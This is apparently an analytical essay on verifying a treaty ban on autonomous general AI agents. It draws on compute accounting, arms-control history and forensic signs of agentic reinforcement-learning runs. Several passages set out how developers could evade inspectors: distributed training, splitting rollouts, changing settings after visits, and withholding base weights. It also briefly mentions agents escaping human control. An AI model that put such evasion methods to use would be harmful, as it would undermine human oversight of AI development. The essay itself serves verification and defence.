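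A larger example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total and V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴. The difference suggests that the extra training took about 10²⁴ operations, but because both estimates are rounded, this figure is little more than an order of magnitude. Training an agent may also take more or less computation than training a reasoning model like R1. On this evidence, a developer could do a substantial amount of post-training in the unexplained hours, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to produce a leading agent.

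The estimate of 4 × 10²³ may be too high for this kind of work. Chips that generate text often wait for data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than chips used only for training. But a developer whose base model already works well in a scaffold may need no further training.

If a developer spent 4 × 10²³ operations on turning a model the size of GPT-4 into an agent, the model's total under Aguirre's accounting would rise by only about 2%. His cap on the rate of use wouldn't help much either, because 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A model with 100 billion parameters can process a million tokens with 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which takes one chip less than ten minutes at the speed assumed above. The cap might restrain an enormous number of agents working at once, but a few dozen would stay far below it.

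### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed limit on operations also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 4 × 10²³ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁵ today, so the example site's unexplained hours would be enough to train a model as capable as one from today's forbidden run. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

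Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research. Their treaty would ban or control work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors would read the training code, and governments would interview the researchers, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. This may be workable, but it loses much of the simplicity that made compute attractive, because someone has to judge whether a piece of research "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) rather than just count chips.

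Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site work alone for a while and then exchange compressed updates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, simulates developers trying to evade the draft treaty over consumer internet connections. In the simulation, two sites with 16 H100s each could pass 10²⁴ operations within two years, with about $1.6 million of hardware. Thirty-four sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each could reach 10²⁵ operations for about $31 million, although the model would be only as good as one from a single-site run of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

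Rahman's figures come from a model calibrated against published experiments, and nobody has demonstrated evasion at the larger scale. The treaty would already make such a run illegal, since it treats networked chips that work together as one cluster, so the difficulty is detecting the run. The treaty also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster to that of 16 H100s, which would rule out the GH200 sites but not the pair of H100 sites. Rahman recommends combining memory limits with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowers. For a tool-only rule, the most worrying point may be Rahman's assumption that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are easier to spread across sites than the pre-training in the simulation.

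*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this kind of evasion to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, since a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers and keep each part below the threshold. It also cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. The objection overstates the problem for the largest runs today, because Rahman's simulated developer needs 4,706 hidden sites and $3.8 billion of hardware to reach 10²⁶ operations. It is much more persuasive for the small runs that could turn an existing model into an agent.

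### Limits on the base model

The best reply to these objections is that an agent gets most of its knowledge and skill from its base model. If a compute limit keeps base models weak enough, low-compute post-training and clever scaffolds can produce only weak agents, and the verifier needn't look for them. The verifier would watch pre-training, the largest and most conspicuous stage, and could tolerate uncertainty about everything that follows.

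This reply works only if the dangerous base model doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues consider inference much harder to verify than training, but they accept that governments have to control it as well once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement needs to be revisited with each generation of models, and limits on new training don't affect weights that developers already have.

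Even if compute could be counted perfectly, a limit on it would enforce a different rule from the one advocates of tool AI want. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but that chain does not include autonomy. He calls such a limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and adds liability and licensing rules, which would still require someone to assess how autonomous a system is.

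## The view that purpose-based bans cannot be verified, and the Biological Weapons Convention

A ban on agents, rather than on large training runs, is purpose-based, meaning that it defines what is forbidden by its intended use. Someone must therefore decide what a developer's models and chips are for, and sceptics doubt that any inspector could do this. If forbidden and permitted work need the same people, equipment and methods, inspectors learn little from seeing only those. To judge the purpose, they would have to see so much that they would also learn commercial and military secrets, which gives the inspected party a good reason to refuse entry.

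The usual precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ weapons programme behind a civilian front.

A tool-only rule is only partly a purpose-based ban, since an observer can watch what a running system does. Purpose matters when the verifier has to interpret something that hasn't yet acted. For instance, a developer that trains a model to repair faulty code in many steps may intend it as an assistant for programmers or as the first part of a general agent, and the training files could look the same in either case.

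### Why some weapons are easier to limit than others

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the success or failure of arms control to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections of a widely used technology reveal more about matters outside the treaty, so states are warier of allowing them.

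| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

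Both difficulties arose with anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In three rounds of failed talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could expose sensitive information about American forces.

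Technologies can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, and a proposed missile freeze failed because the Soviets refused inspections. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while Soviet space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this more to the physical separation than to better spy satellites.

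Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because any sign of a system's use lies deep in its code and because AI will be part of so many other military and commercial systems. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done. For a tool-only rule, this would mean policing what agents do rather than preventing anyone from building them.

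Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI is an extrapolation, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. In an online appendix, they quickly code semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they leave both out of the main test, partly because states have had little reason to limit them and including them would exaggerate the effect of technology. They also ask whether an observer can tell military AI from civilian AI. A tool-only rule would ban autonomous general agents for both armies and companies, so a verifier would instead need to tell agents from tools, which may be easier or harder.

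### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain with a mathematical model why two states may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. One state might secretly arm and the other watches it. In each period, the first state can spend *k* on an attempt that succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt doesn't succeed, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total benefit of a deal to the two states, *G* the advantage that the first would gain by arming successfully instead of suffering the punishment for cheating, and *δ* a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. A deal without inspections can work only if

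*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.*

The left side is the most the cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating.

Using invented figures, let *λ* be 0.1, *S* 10, *G* 60 and *k* 1, and treat *δ* as 1. Cheating is then worth 5 and the expected penalty is 1 + 9*τ*, so the watching state needs at least a 44% chance of detection. If spies and satellites provide only 20%, inspectors have to supply the rest. But inspectors may also learn where the other side is weak. Suppose that by the time the chance of detection reaches 30%, they have learned so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and attack. No level of inspection then works, because the watching state would attack before the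 chance of detection was high enough to deter cheating.

Iraq in the 1990s came close to this situation. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A verifier could make the same mistake with an AI developer that refuses access to its training code, since the developer may only be protecting its best methods from a rival.

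Negotiators have sometimes found ways around the problem. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The eventual solution included a sensor at one Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose is meant to do the same for AI. This would be harder, because the cluster would need a definition of an agent that a program can apply, while the sensor only had to recognise a known type of missile.

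Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, so that inspectors wouldn't have had to distinguish lorries from military transport. Such a ban, which resembles the conservative limits on AI training discussed earlier, would have cost the economy enormously.

Political changes can make states more willing to accept the risk. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can lead states that expect deception to try a deal with intensive verification.

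### Three inspections or seven

Mark Daley applied this research to AI in War on the Rocks in August 2026. He begins with the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Arms controllers discuss this question as "adequate verification". The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

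Daley then imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. He thinks a large cluster is easier to monitor than a biological plant, because it draws a lot of power and depends on chips from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. While checking one declaration, a monitor might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

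He therefore proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it conjecture that this can work against a hostile state.

He also argues that better technology may make the bargain harder to strike. Software that can spot an undeclared training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, especially if it combines them with satellite images and hiring data. A state would have to consider what a rival with better AI could infer from those reports years later.

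Daley's agreement would require only warning of large training runs. It would not ban them or require anyone to decide whether a run produced a tool or an agent. Verifying a tool-only rule would probably require more access, so his worries about secrecy apply more strongly to it.

### A ban without inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture is illegal if it has no peaceful purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) defends this broad definition because it can cover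 technologies that nobody had thought of when governments wrote it.

The negotiators left out verification because it would have required intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union was expected to reject. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, the United States had also decided that germ weapons had little military value and assumed that the Soviet Union would see little reason to cheat.

That assumption was wrong. The Soviet leadership had ordered a modern germ weapons programme in 1971, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that served as cover. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Many Biopreparat sites also made real medicines and veterinary products. Newly recruited scientists often thought they were doing ordinary research on disease. At the second level of clearance, their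 superiors told them the work was for defence against American weapons. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level. Junior staff could therefore have given an inspector false answers that they believed were true.

In April 1979, staff at a military compound in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped, killing dozens of people downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, took the victims to a separate hospital and resurfaced large parts of the compound. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the patients. Yet outside experts kept arguing about the cause, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

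Foreign governments learned much more from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for well over a decade. Insiders at AI companies could also reveal violations, but the Soviet case shows that this can take a long time when staff fear punishment and know only a fraction of the work.

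Britain, Russia and the United States agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to one another's biological sites. Teams visited non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but the governments could not agree on terms for military ones, and the process lapsed. Visits under a separate American programme to secure former Soviet weapons sites revealed more. Smithson reports that American agencies had thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, until visitors saw plants such as the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. With ten fermenters, each four storeys high, that plant could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months.

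Meanwhile, the Convention's members were negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and business secrets. The biotechnology industry had also lobbied hard against inspections. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the causes, and thinks ordinary politics played a part as well as the nature of the technology.

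Members set up a new working group at their 2022 review conference. Its mandate includes help with peaceful biology as well as ways to strengthen the treaty (*BWC Article X*, 2025). In the Convention's fiftieth year, NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (2025) still found no robust way to assess compliance, and Daley wrote in August 2026 that the Convention had no standing verification system.

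This history supports the sceptics' view that a state can hide a very large forbidden programme inside permitted work for many years if nobody has a right to inspect it. It is weaker evidence that inspections would fail, because the Soviet programme never faced a full inspection system.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors investigated Iraq's laboratories, and Smithson credits them with forcing Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman instead credit the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal in August 1995. Both accounts are partly right. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted filling weapons with them only after Kamal left. The inspectors also had powers that a defeated country could hardly refuse and that a large AI power would be unlikely to grant.

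### What chemical inspectors can check

The best answer to the sceptics comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has a purpose test too. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted purposes and holds types and quantities that fit them. But it also gives inspectors three lists, called schedules, to work from:

- **Schedule 1** covers warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of the ingredients closest to them, which have few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
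- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial use that a state could divert to weapons.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

Countries declare their plants, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague visit them. The inspectors look for listed chemicals that the plant did not declare, or quantities that don't fit its stated business. They don't have to determine what anyone intends, although an unusual quantity may be good evidence of intent.

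Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not easily explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. They classify both technologies as little used by armed forces, widely used in the economy, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. They argue that civilian concerns carried less weight in the chemical case. By the 1990s the chemical industry was old and heavily regulated, so inspectors would learn few valuable secrets, and governments persuaded companies to cooperate. Biotechnology firms, however, were making new discoveries that they wanted to protect. AI developers look much more like the biotechnology firms in this respect.

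Listing also has limits, because a list can't help inspectors find a chemical that isn't on it. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical stockpile. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that was not on the schedules. The purpose test had already made the attack illegal, but members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019.

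Legislators could write similar schedules for a tool-only rule. The strictest schedule might cover training environments that reward a model for pursuing open-ended goals without supervision. The second could cover recorded attempts at long tasks in a browser or a code repository, which developers would have to declare and explain. The third would cover general models and common scaffolds, which developers would have to report only above a certain scale. A broad clause against autonomous general agents would cover new methods that the schedules don't list.

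Such lists would probably be easier to evade than the chemical ones. Sarin has the same structure in every laboratory, so a chemist can identify it, but a developer can rewrite the files of a training environment or split up its rollouts as described earlier. Inspectors would have to update the lists often, which would require access to new research and raise the problem of secrecy again.

### How well biology predicts AI

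The comparison with biology works better for some parts of an AI project than for others.

| In biology | In AI | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermenter | Training cluster | The same equipment serves permitted and forbidden work | Fermenters are common, but few factories make advanced AI chips |
| Strain of a microbe | Model weights | Both are easy to copy and have legitimate uses | A laboratory can identify a known strain, but nobody can read all of a model's abilities from its weights |
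| Bomb or spray tank | Scaffold | Each helps turn the ingredient into something that can act | A germ bomb has no peaceful use, while scaffolds have many |
| Biodefence | Safety research | Researchers may create a danger in order to study it | Computers can record every experiment automatically |

The most important difference between verifying limits on AI and verifying a ban on biological weapons is that inspectors could register new AI chips at the factory, but could not keep a register of every fermenter in the world. Breweries, vaccine factories and weapons plants can all use fermenters, and Smithson notes that biological weapons sites have few features visible from outside.

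However, the register would show only where chips are. As the compute accounts showed, a developer might turn an existing model into an agent using a small fraction of a declared site's chip-hours. That would be more like a small germ weapons laboratory inside a pharmaceutical company than a plant like Stepnogorsk. Anyone with stolen or published weights can also skip the expensive first stage of training, which makes the resemblance closer.

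Model weights are harder for inspectors to assess than a microbial strain. Inspectors can identify anthrax even if they can't tell why it is there, but they may not know whether a general model can act as an agent until they have built a scaffold and tried it. On the other hand, running many copies of a large model requires chips the whole time, whereas a stolen microbe can multiply in ordinary equipment.

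Safety research could become a loophole. Researchers who want to know how an autonomous agent might escape human control may need to build one, just as vaccine researchers need dangerous pathogens. Exempting all such research would let any developer claim that its agent was built for safety, but banning it would prevent useful work. A compromise would be a cap like the one-tonne limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could allow a fixed number of chip-hours for such experiments at a few declared sites, with a full record of each run.

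Governments could also try to make tools and agents easier to tell apart, as missiles became easier to tell from space rockets once the two had separate sites. They might require all multi-step training to happen in licensed clusters, and let other clusters run only approved models. A multi-step training run found anywhere else would then be a breach, whatever its purpose. The verifier would still need a way to recognise such a run from the files and measurements it leaves behind.

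## What inspectors could look for in a training run

If a developer handed over every file from a training run, and the files were genuine, inspectors could probably recognise agentic reinforcement learning. Such a run needs environments, tasks and scorers, which leave records. Interpreting the records is harder than finding them, because developers also use many of the same environments, tasks and scorers for permitted training, product tests and safety research.

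### What an agent run leaves behind

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full example from Amazon, in which one training program put a public base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages of post-training. The model first learned to imitate about nine million worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning on single answers in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In the next three stages, it was trained as an agent and operated simulated business software, a computer's command line and a web search tool. The last stage improved the quality of its ordinary replies.

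The first agent stage used 1,000 simulated environments, each with a database and tools for changing it. In one, the model had to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks in a music service. When the model stopped, a short program checked the database and gave a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Each command-line task is a folder containing a written instruction, a recipe for building a simulated computer, and tests to run on that computer after the attempt. The simulated computer is a sandbox, meaning that the model's commands shouldn't affect anything outside it. Each attempt produces a record of its tokens, its reward and why it ended, such as because the model gave a final answer or used up its allowed tool calls.

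Large developers run millions of sandboxes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one unit of DeepSeek's platform starts about three million sandboxes a day on roughly 160 servers, and that a single job can request 32,000. The typical sandbox lasts about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

Much of this evidence is located away from the AI chips. Since its V4.1 model, DeepSeek has run the agent loop on the sandbox platform instead of inside the training job, and at busy times it moves some sandboxes to cloud machines. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a similar separation between the service that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them. An inspector who examined only the chips and the training program could miss most of the signs in this table.

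| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment code | The model had somewhere to act | Staff only tested models there | Match its dates and versions with the training logs |
| Sandboxes | The model made long attempts on simulated computers | Staff ran code from single answers, or safety tests | Measure how long each lasted and how many commands it received |
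| Task sets | The goals take several actions | The tasks belong to a benchmark or a narrow product | Try to solve a sample in one answer |
| Reward functions | The scorer examines the result of a long attempt | Single programming answers also need tests | Recompute the reward from the prompt and answer alone |
| Rollouts with tool calls | The model acted and saw the results | It used a calculator once before answering | Count the actions that followed an earlier result |
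| Turn limits | The developer allowed long attempts | Nobody changed a default setting | Compare the limit with the actual attempts |
| Token budgets | There was room for a long attempt | The model reasoned at length before one answer | Separate the model's tokens from those of its tools |
| Checkpoints | The weights changed between two dates | All training produces checkpoints | Re-run the interval, and test both versions on agent tasks |
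| Evaluation dashboards | Staff tracked agent scores during training | They were watching for dangerous abilities | Find out whether those scores decided which checkpoint they kept |

Evaluations are the hardest innocent explanation to rule out, because DeepSeek's evaluations go through much the same steps as its training rollouts. Only training then uses the model's attempts to change its weights, so inspectors have to trace the attempts into the training program. In Amazon's system, each training rollout reaches that program with the probability the model gave to each token and a mask marking which tokens to learn from. An evaluation doesn't need either, although the software might save both anyway.

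Inspectors could check which benchmarks appear on the training dashboards, because a developer can use those scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. In the single-answer programming stage, Chang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on a programming benchmark. A developer could do the same with an agent benchmark during permitted training, and so select for agent ability without rewarding a multi-step attempt.

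A wide variety of training environments is some evidence that an agent is general. An agent that only books travel needs a few simulated airlines and hotels, whereas DeepSeek's platform served more than 100,000 different task workspaces in one week for its containers, which are one type of sandbox. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that training in such environments aims to produce behaviour that carries over to settings the model has never seen.

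### What to measure in the rollouts

The simplest measurement is the number of turns in which the model acted after seeing the result of an earlier action. *ProRL Agent* reports that many multi-turn rollouts take dozens of steps. In Amazon's web search stage, the median successful attempt made about 25 tool calls, and by the end of training one in ten made more than 54. Counting messages instead of actions would mislead inspectors. For example, conversations in Amazon's instruction-following stage averaged about six turns, but the model wrote only the final reply.

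The total length of a model's output is a poor guide to whether it is being trained as an agent. Amazon eventually allowed 128,000 tokens for a single programming answer, the same as for an entire web search attempt and four times the limit in the business software stage. An inspector who looked only at token limits would think the model solving contest problems was more like an agent than the one operating a database.

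The share of tokens that come from tool results is more useful. Developers can normally calculate it because they mark tool results so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. In Amazon's first stage, the model learned from 61% of the 44.5 billion tokens, and the rest were system instructions, users' messages and tool results. Inspectors would want a separate figure for tool results.

Measuring the share of tokens that come from tools also helps when a developer splits a fifty-step rollout into fifty single-action exercises. Suppose each action takes 100 tokens and each result 400. About 80% of the tokens in the original rollout come from tools, and the share hardly changes after the split because each exercise includes the earlier results in its prompt. Each prompt also begins with the entire previous prompt, so inspectors could use a program to reassemble the rollout. If the developer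 kept only one exercise from each rollout, inspectors could no longer do this, but the share would still be high. A debugging assistant could have a similar share for innocent reasons, so a high share would justify further inspection but wouldn't be enough to conclude that the developer is training a general agent.

A stronger check concerns when the reward arrives. For a single answer, the scorer needs only the prompt and the answer. For a long task, it needs the state of the environment after the last action. GRPO, a common training method that Amazon used in its agent stages, compares a group of attempts at the same task. In its usual form, attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ* receives the advantage

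*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)*

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training then favours the attempts with a positive advantage, and every action in an attempt shares the credit for the final outcome.

Inspectors could take an exercise that supposedly rewards one action and try to recompute its reward from the prompt and that action. If they can't, because the score depended on something that happened forty steps later, the exercise came from a longer task. A developer could get around this test by training a second model to predict how promising each action is and using its score as the reward. Inspectors would have to find out what data the second model was trained on.

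The share of training compute spent on multi-step tasks shows how much effort a developer made, but is weak evidence of the result. Amazon's agent training stage on business software ran for 68 steps with 3,072 rollouts each, at around 15,000 tokens per rollout, or about 3.1 billion tokens. The model uses *N* = 12 billion parameters for each token, so at *8N* operations per token, the stage took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting discarded attempts. A similar estimate gives about 10²² operations for three passes through the imitation data, so the agent stage used roughly 3% as much compute as the imitation stage.

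Even so, the model's success rate on a retail customer service benchmark rose from 74% to 84%. The unexplained hours at the example data centre described earlier would provide enough raw operations to run this agent stage more than a thousand times, though each run would take longer than this estimate implies if chips had to wait for sandboxes. A small share of compute is therefore weak evidence that the agent training didn't matter.

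### Two runs with the same code

Suppose a developer declares two runs that start from the same weights. Run A trains the model to solve programming problems in one answer. Run B lets the model take up to 200 steps in a simulated computer. The comparison below follows the pattern of Amazon's programming and command-line stages.

| File or record | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Identical | Identical |
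| Settings | One answer, no tools | Up to 200 steps, one tool that runs commands |
| Task files | A problem and some tests | An instruction, a recipe for a simulated computer, and some tests |
| Reward function | Runs the tests on the submitted code | Runs the tests on the computer after the last step |
| Rollouts | A prompt and one answer | Alternating commands and outputs |
| Sandbox log | One brief execution per answer | One session per attempt, often lasting many minutes |
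| Finished weights | A file of numbers | A file of the same size with different numbers |

An inspector who read only the main training program could not tell whether a run was training a tool or an autonomous general agent. In *Relax* (2026), a training system, researchers define the rollouts, rewards and tools in a separate workspace so that they can change them without touching the training internals. Inspectors would need that workspace as well as the main program.

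The step limit is a setting that the developer could change after the visit. If Run A has no simulated computers, raising its limit from 1 to 200 would achieve little, because nothing would respond to the model's first action. The developer would also have to add a tool, a supply of sandboxes and new tasks. But if the developer had already connected these to Run A and set the limit to 1, it would only have to raise the limit and continue from the latest checkpoint.

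A change of settings during a run isn't suspicious in itself, and a rule that froze every setting would interfere with ordinary work. Chang and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length after 23 steps of their programming stage because the model's answers kept reaching the limit, then resumed from the same checkpoint. They also allowed their web search agent 100 tool calls in training but 200 in evaluation.

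Inspectors would do better to examine the run after it ends. If the developer began training an agent after the visit, the rollouts from those days would contain attempts with many actions, and the sandbox logs would contain long sessions. A developer that substituted false single-answer rollouts would have to alter the sandbox logs to match, and re-running the training between two checkpoints with the false rollouts should produce different weights from the saved ones. The verifier could also require a hash of the settings with every checkpoint and forbid developers from connecting simulated computers to any run they declare as single-answer.

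All of this depends on developers keeping the records. Amazon destroys each sandbox when its attempt ends, so the rollout may be the only detailed account of what happened inside. Rollouts take up little storage space, and at four bytes per token, all those from the business software stage would fit in about 13 gigabytes. The simulated computers need far more space, with those active on DeepSeek's platform in one week taking up more than 130 terabytes, but inspectors could settle for a random sample.

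Developers might not keep such records unless the law requires it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. These figures don't show what the developers kept privately.

### Agent training by imitation

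A developer can also train an agent without reinforcement learning by having the model imitate recorded attempts by other agents. The training clause sketched earlier would miss this because it covers only rewards. In Amazon's imitation stage, agent examples made up 46% of the samples and 34% of the tokens the model learned from. All of these examples came from public collections, many of which contained attempts generated by other companies' models.

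Inspectors could recognise most of these imitation examples by their alternating tool calls and results. A developer may have an innocent reason to include them, because a permitted assistant may need to learn how to look something up or run a calculation. Legislators could cap the number of actions in each example, but a developer could split examples as easily as rollouts. Split examples would be harder to detect than split rollouts in one respect, because an imitation example needs no reward that an inspector could try to recompute.

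### Whether the finished weights reveal undeclared training

If the developer deleted its records or never declared the run, inspectors would have to look for traces in the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether an auditor can tell if a particular prompt was used in reinforcement learning. The method is white-box, meaning the auditor has the model's weights and can see the probability it assigns to each token. The auditor also needs the weights from before the reinforcement learning, a way to score answers, and a list of prompts to test.

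For each prompt, the auditor draws eight answers from the earlier model and eight from the finished one. The auditor then compares how often each model succeeds and measures how far the finished model's probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. A small classifier, trained on prompts whose history the auditor knows, combines these measurements into a score.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using two reinforcement learning methods. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last column gives the share of training prompts that the detection method caught while wrongly flagging one in a thousand others.

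| Prompts | AUC across the four models | Training prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.71–0.84 | 7–15% |
| Both versions of the model always succeeded | 0.49–0.55 | 0.5–3% |
| Both versions always failed | 0.53–0.69 | 0–6% |
| The rest | 0.77–0.94 | 13–28% |

The formula for the advantage explains the poor results on prompts that the earlier model had already mastered. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each *rᵢ* equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to the change in weights. An auditor then has little to find, even though the developer used the prompt. False alarms also tended to occur on easy prompts, because training on other problems had made the model more reliable on those too.

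This weakness may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Developers already have a reason to drop prompts that the model always solves, because these waste computation. Chang and colleagues dropped them in most of their reinforcement learning stages, which left the kind of prompts that Liu and colleagues found easiest to detect. The exception is a base model that already handles most agent tasks well. Training it on those tasks would leave few traces, though its developer would also have little reason to do so.

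Inspectors could also combine many weak results. Suppose they test 2,000 tasks from a public collection that a developer denies using. If the method catches 10% of training prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of others, they would expect about 200 hits if the denial is false and about two if it is true. They would also need to test similar tasks that the developer could not have used, to make sure that general improvement wasn't causing the hits. And they would have to guess which collection the developer used, while a developer that builds its own environments doesn't need a public one.

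The study is only a rough guide to long agent runs. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, and early in training their method did little better than chance. Amazon's business software stage used each of its roughly 2,000 tasks between one and two times on average, and its web search stage ended before it had used every question once, so each task would probably leave much fainter traces. On a dataset of tool use, the method reached an AUC of about 0.70 and caught about 23% of the training prompts, but the reward there depended on whether the model produced the correct tool call, which is much simpler than a 200-step session.

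Hiding the traces is fairly difficult if the auditor has the weights. Adding noise to the model's probabilities made only a modest difference, as did most attempts to keep the model closer to its starting point during training. Paraphrasing its answers worked better, but only against an auditor who sees only the text. A developer would find it more practical to withhold the right starting weights. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can often identify which base model a finished model came from. That might not help if the developer had put the base model through months of permitted training before the forbidden run, since the comparison would then mix the effects of both.

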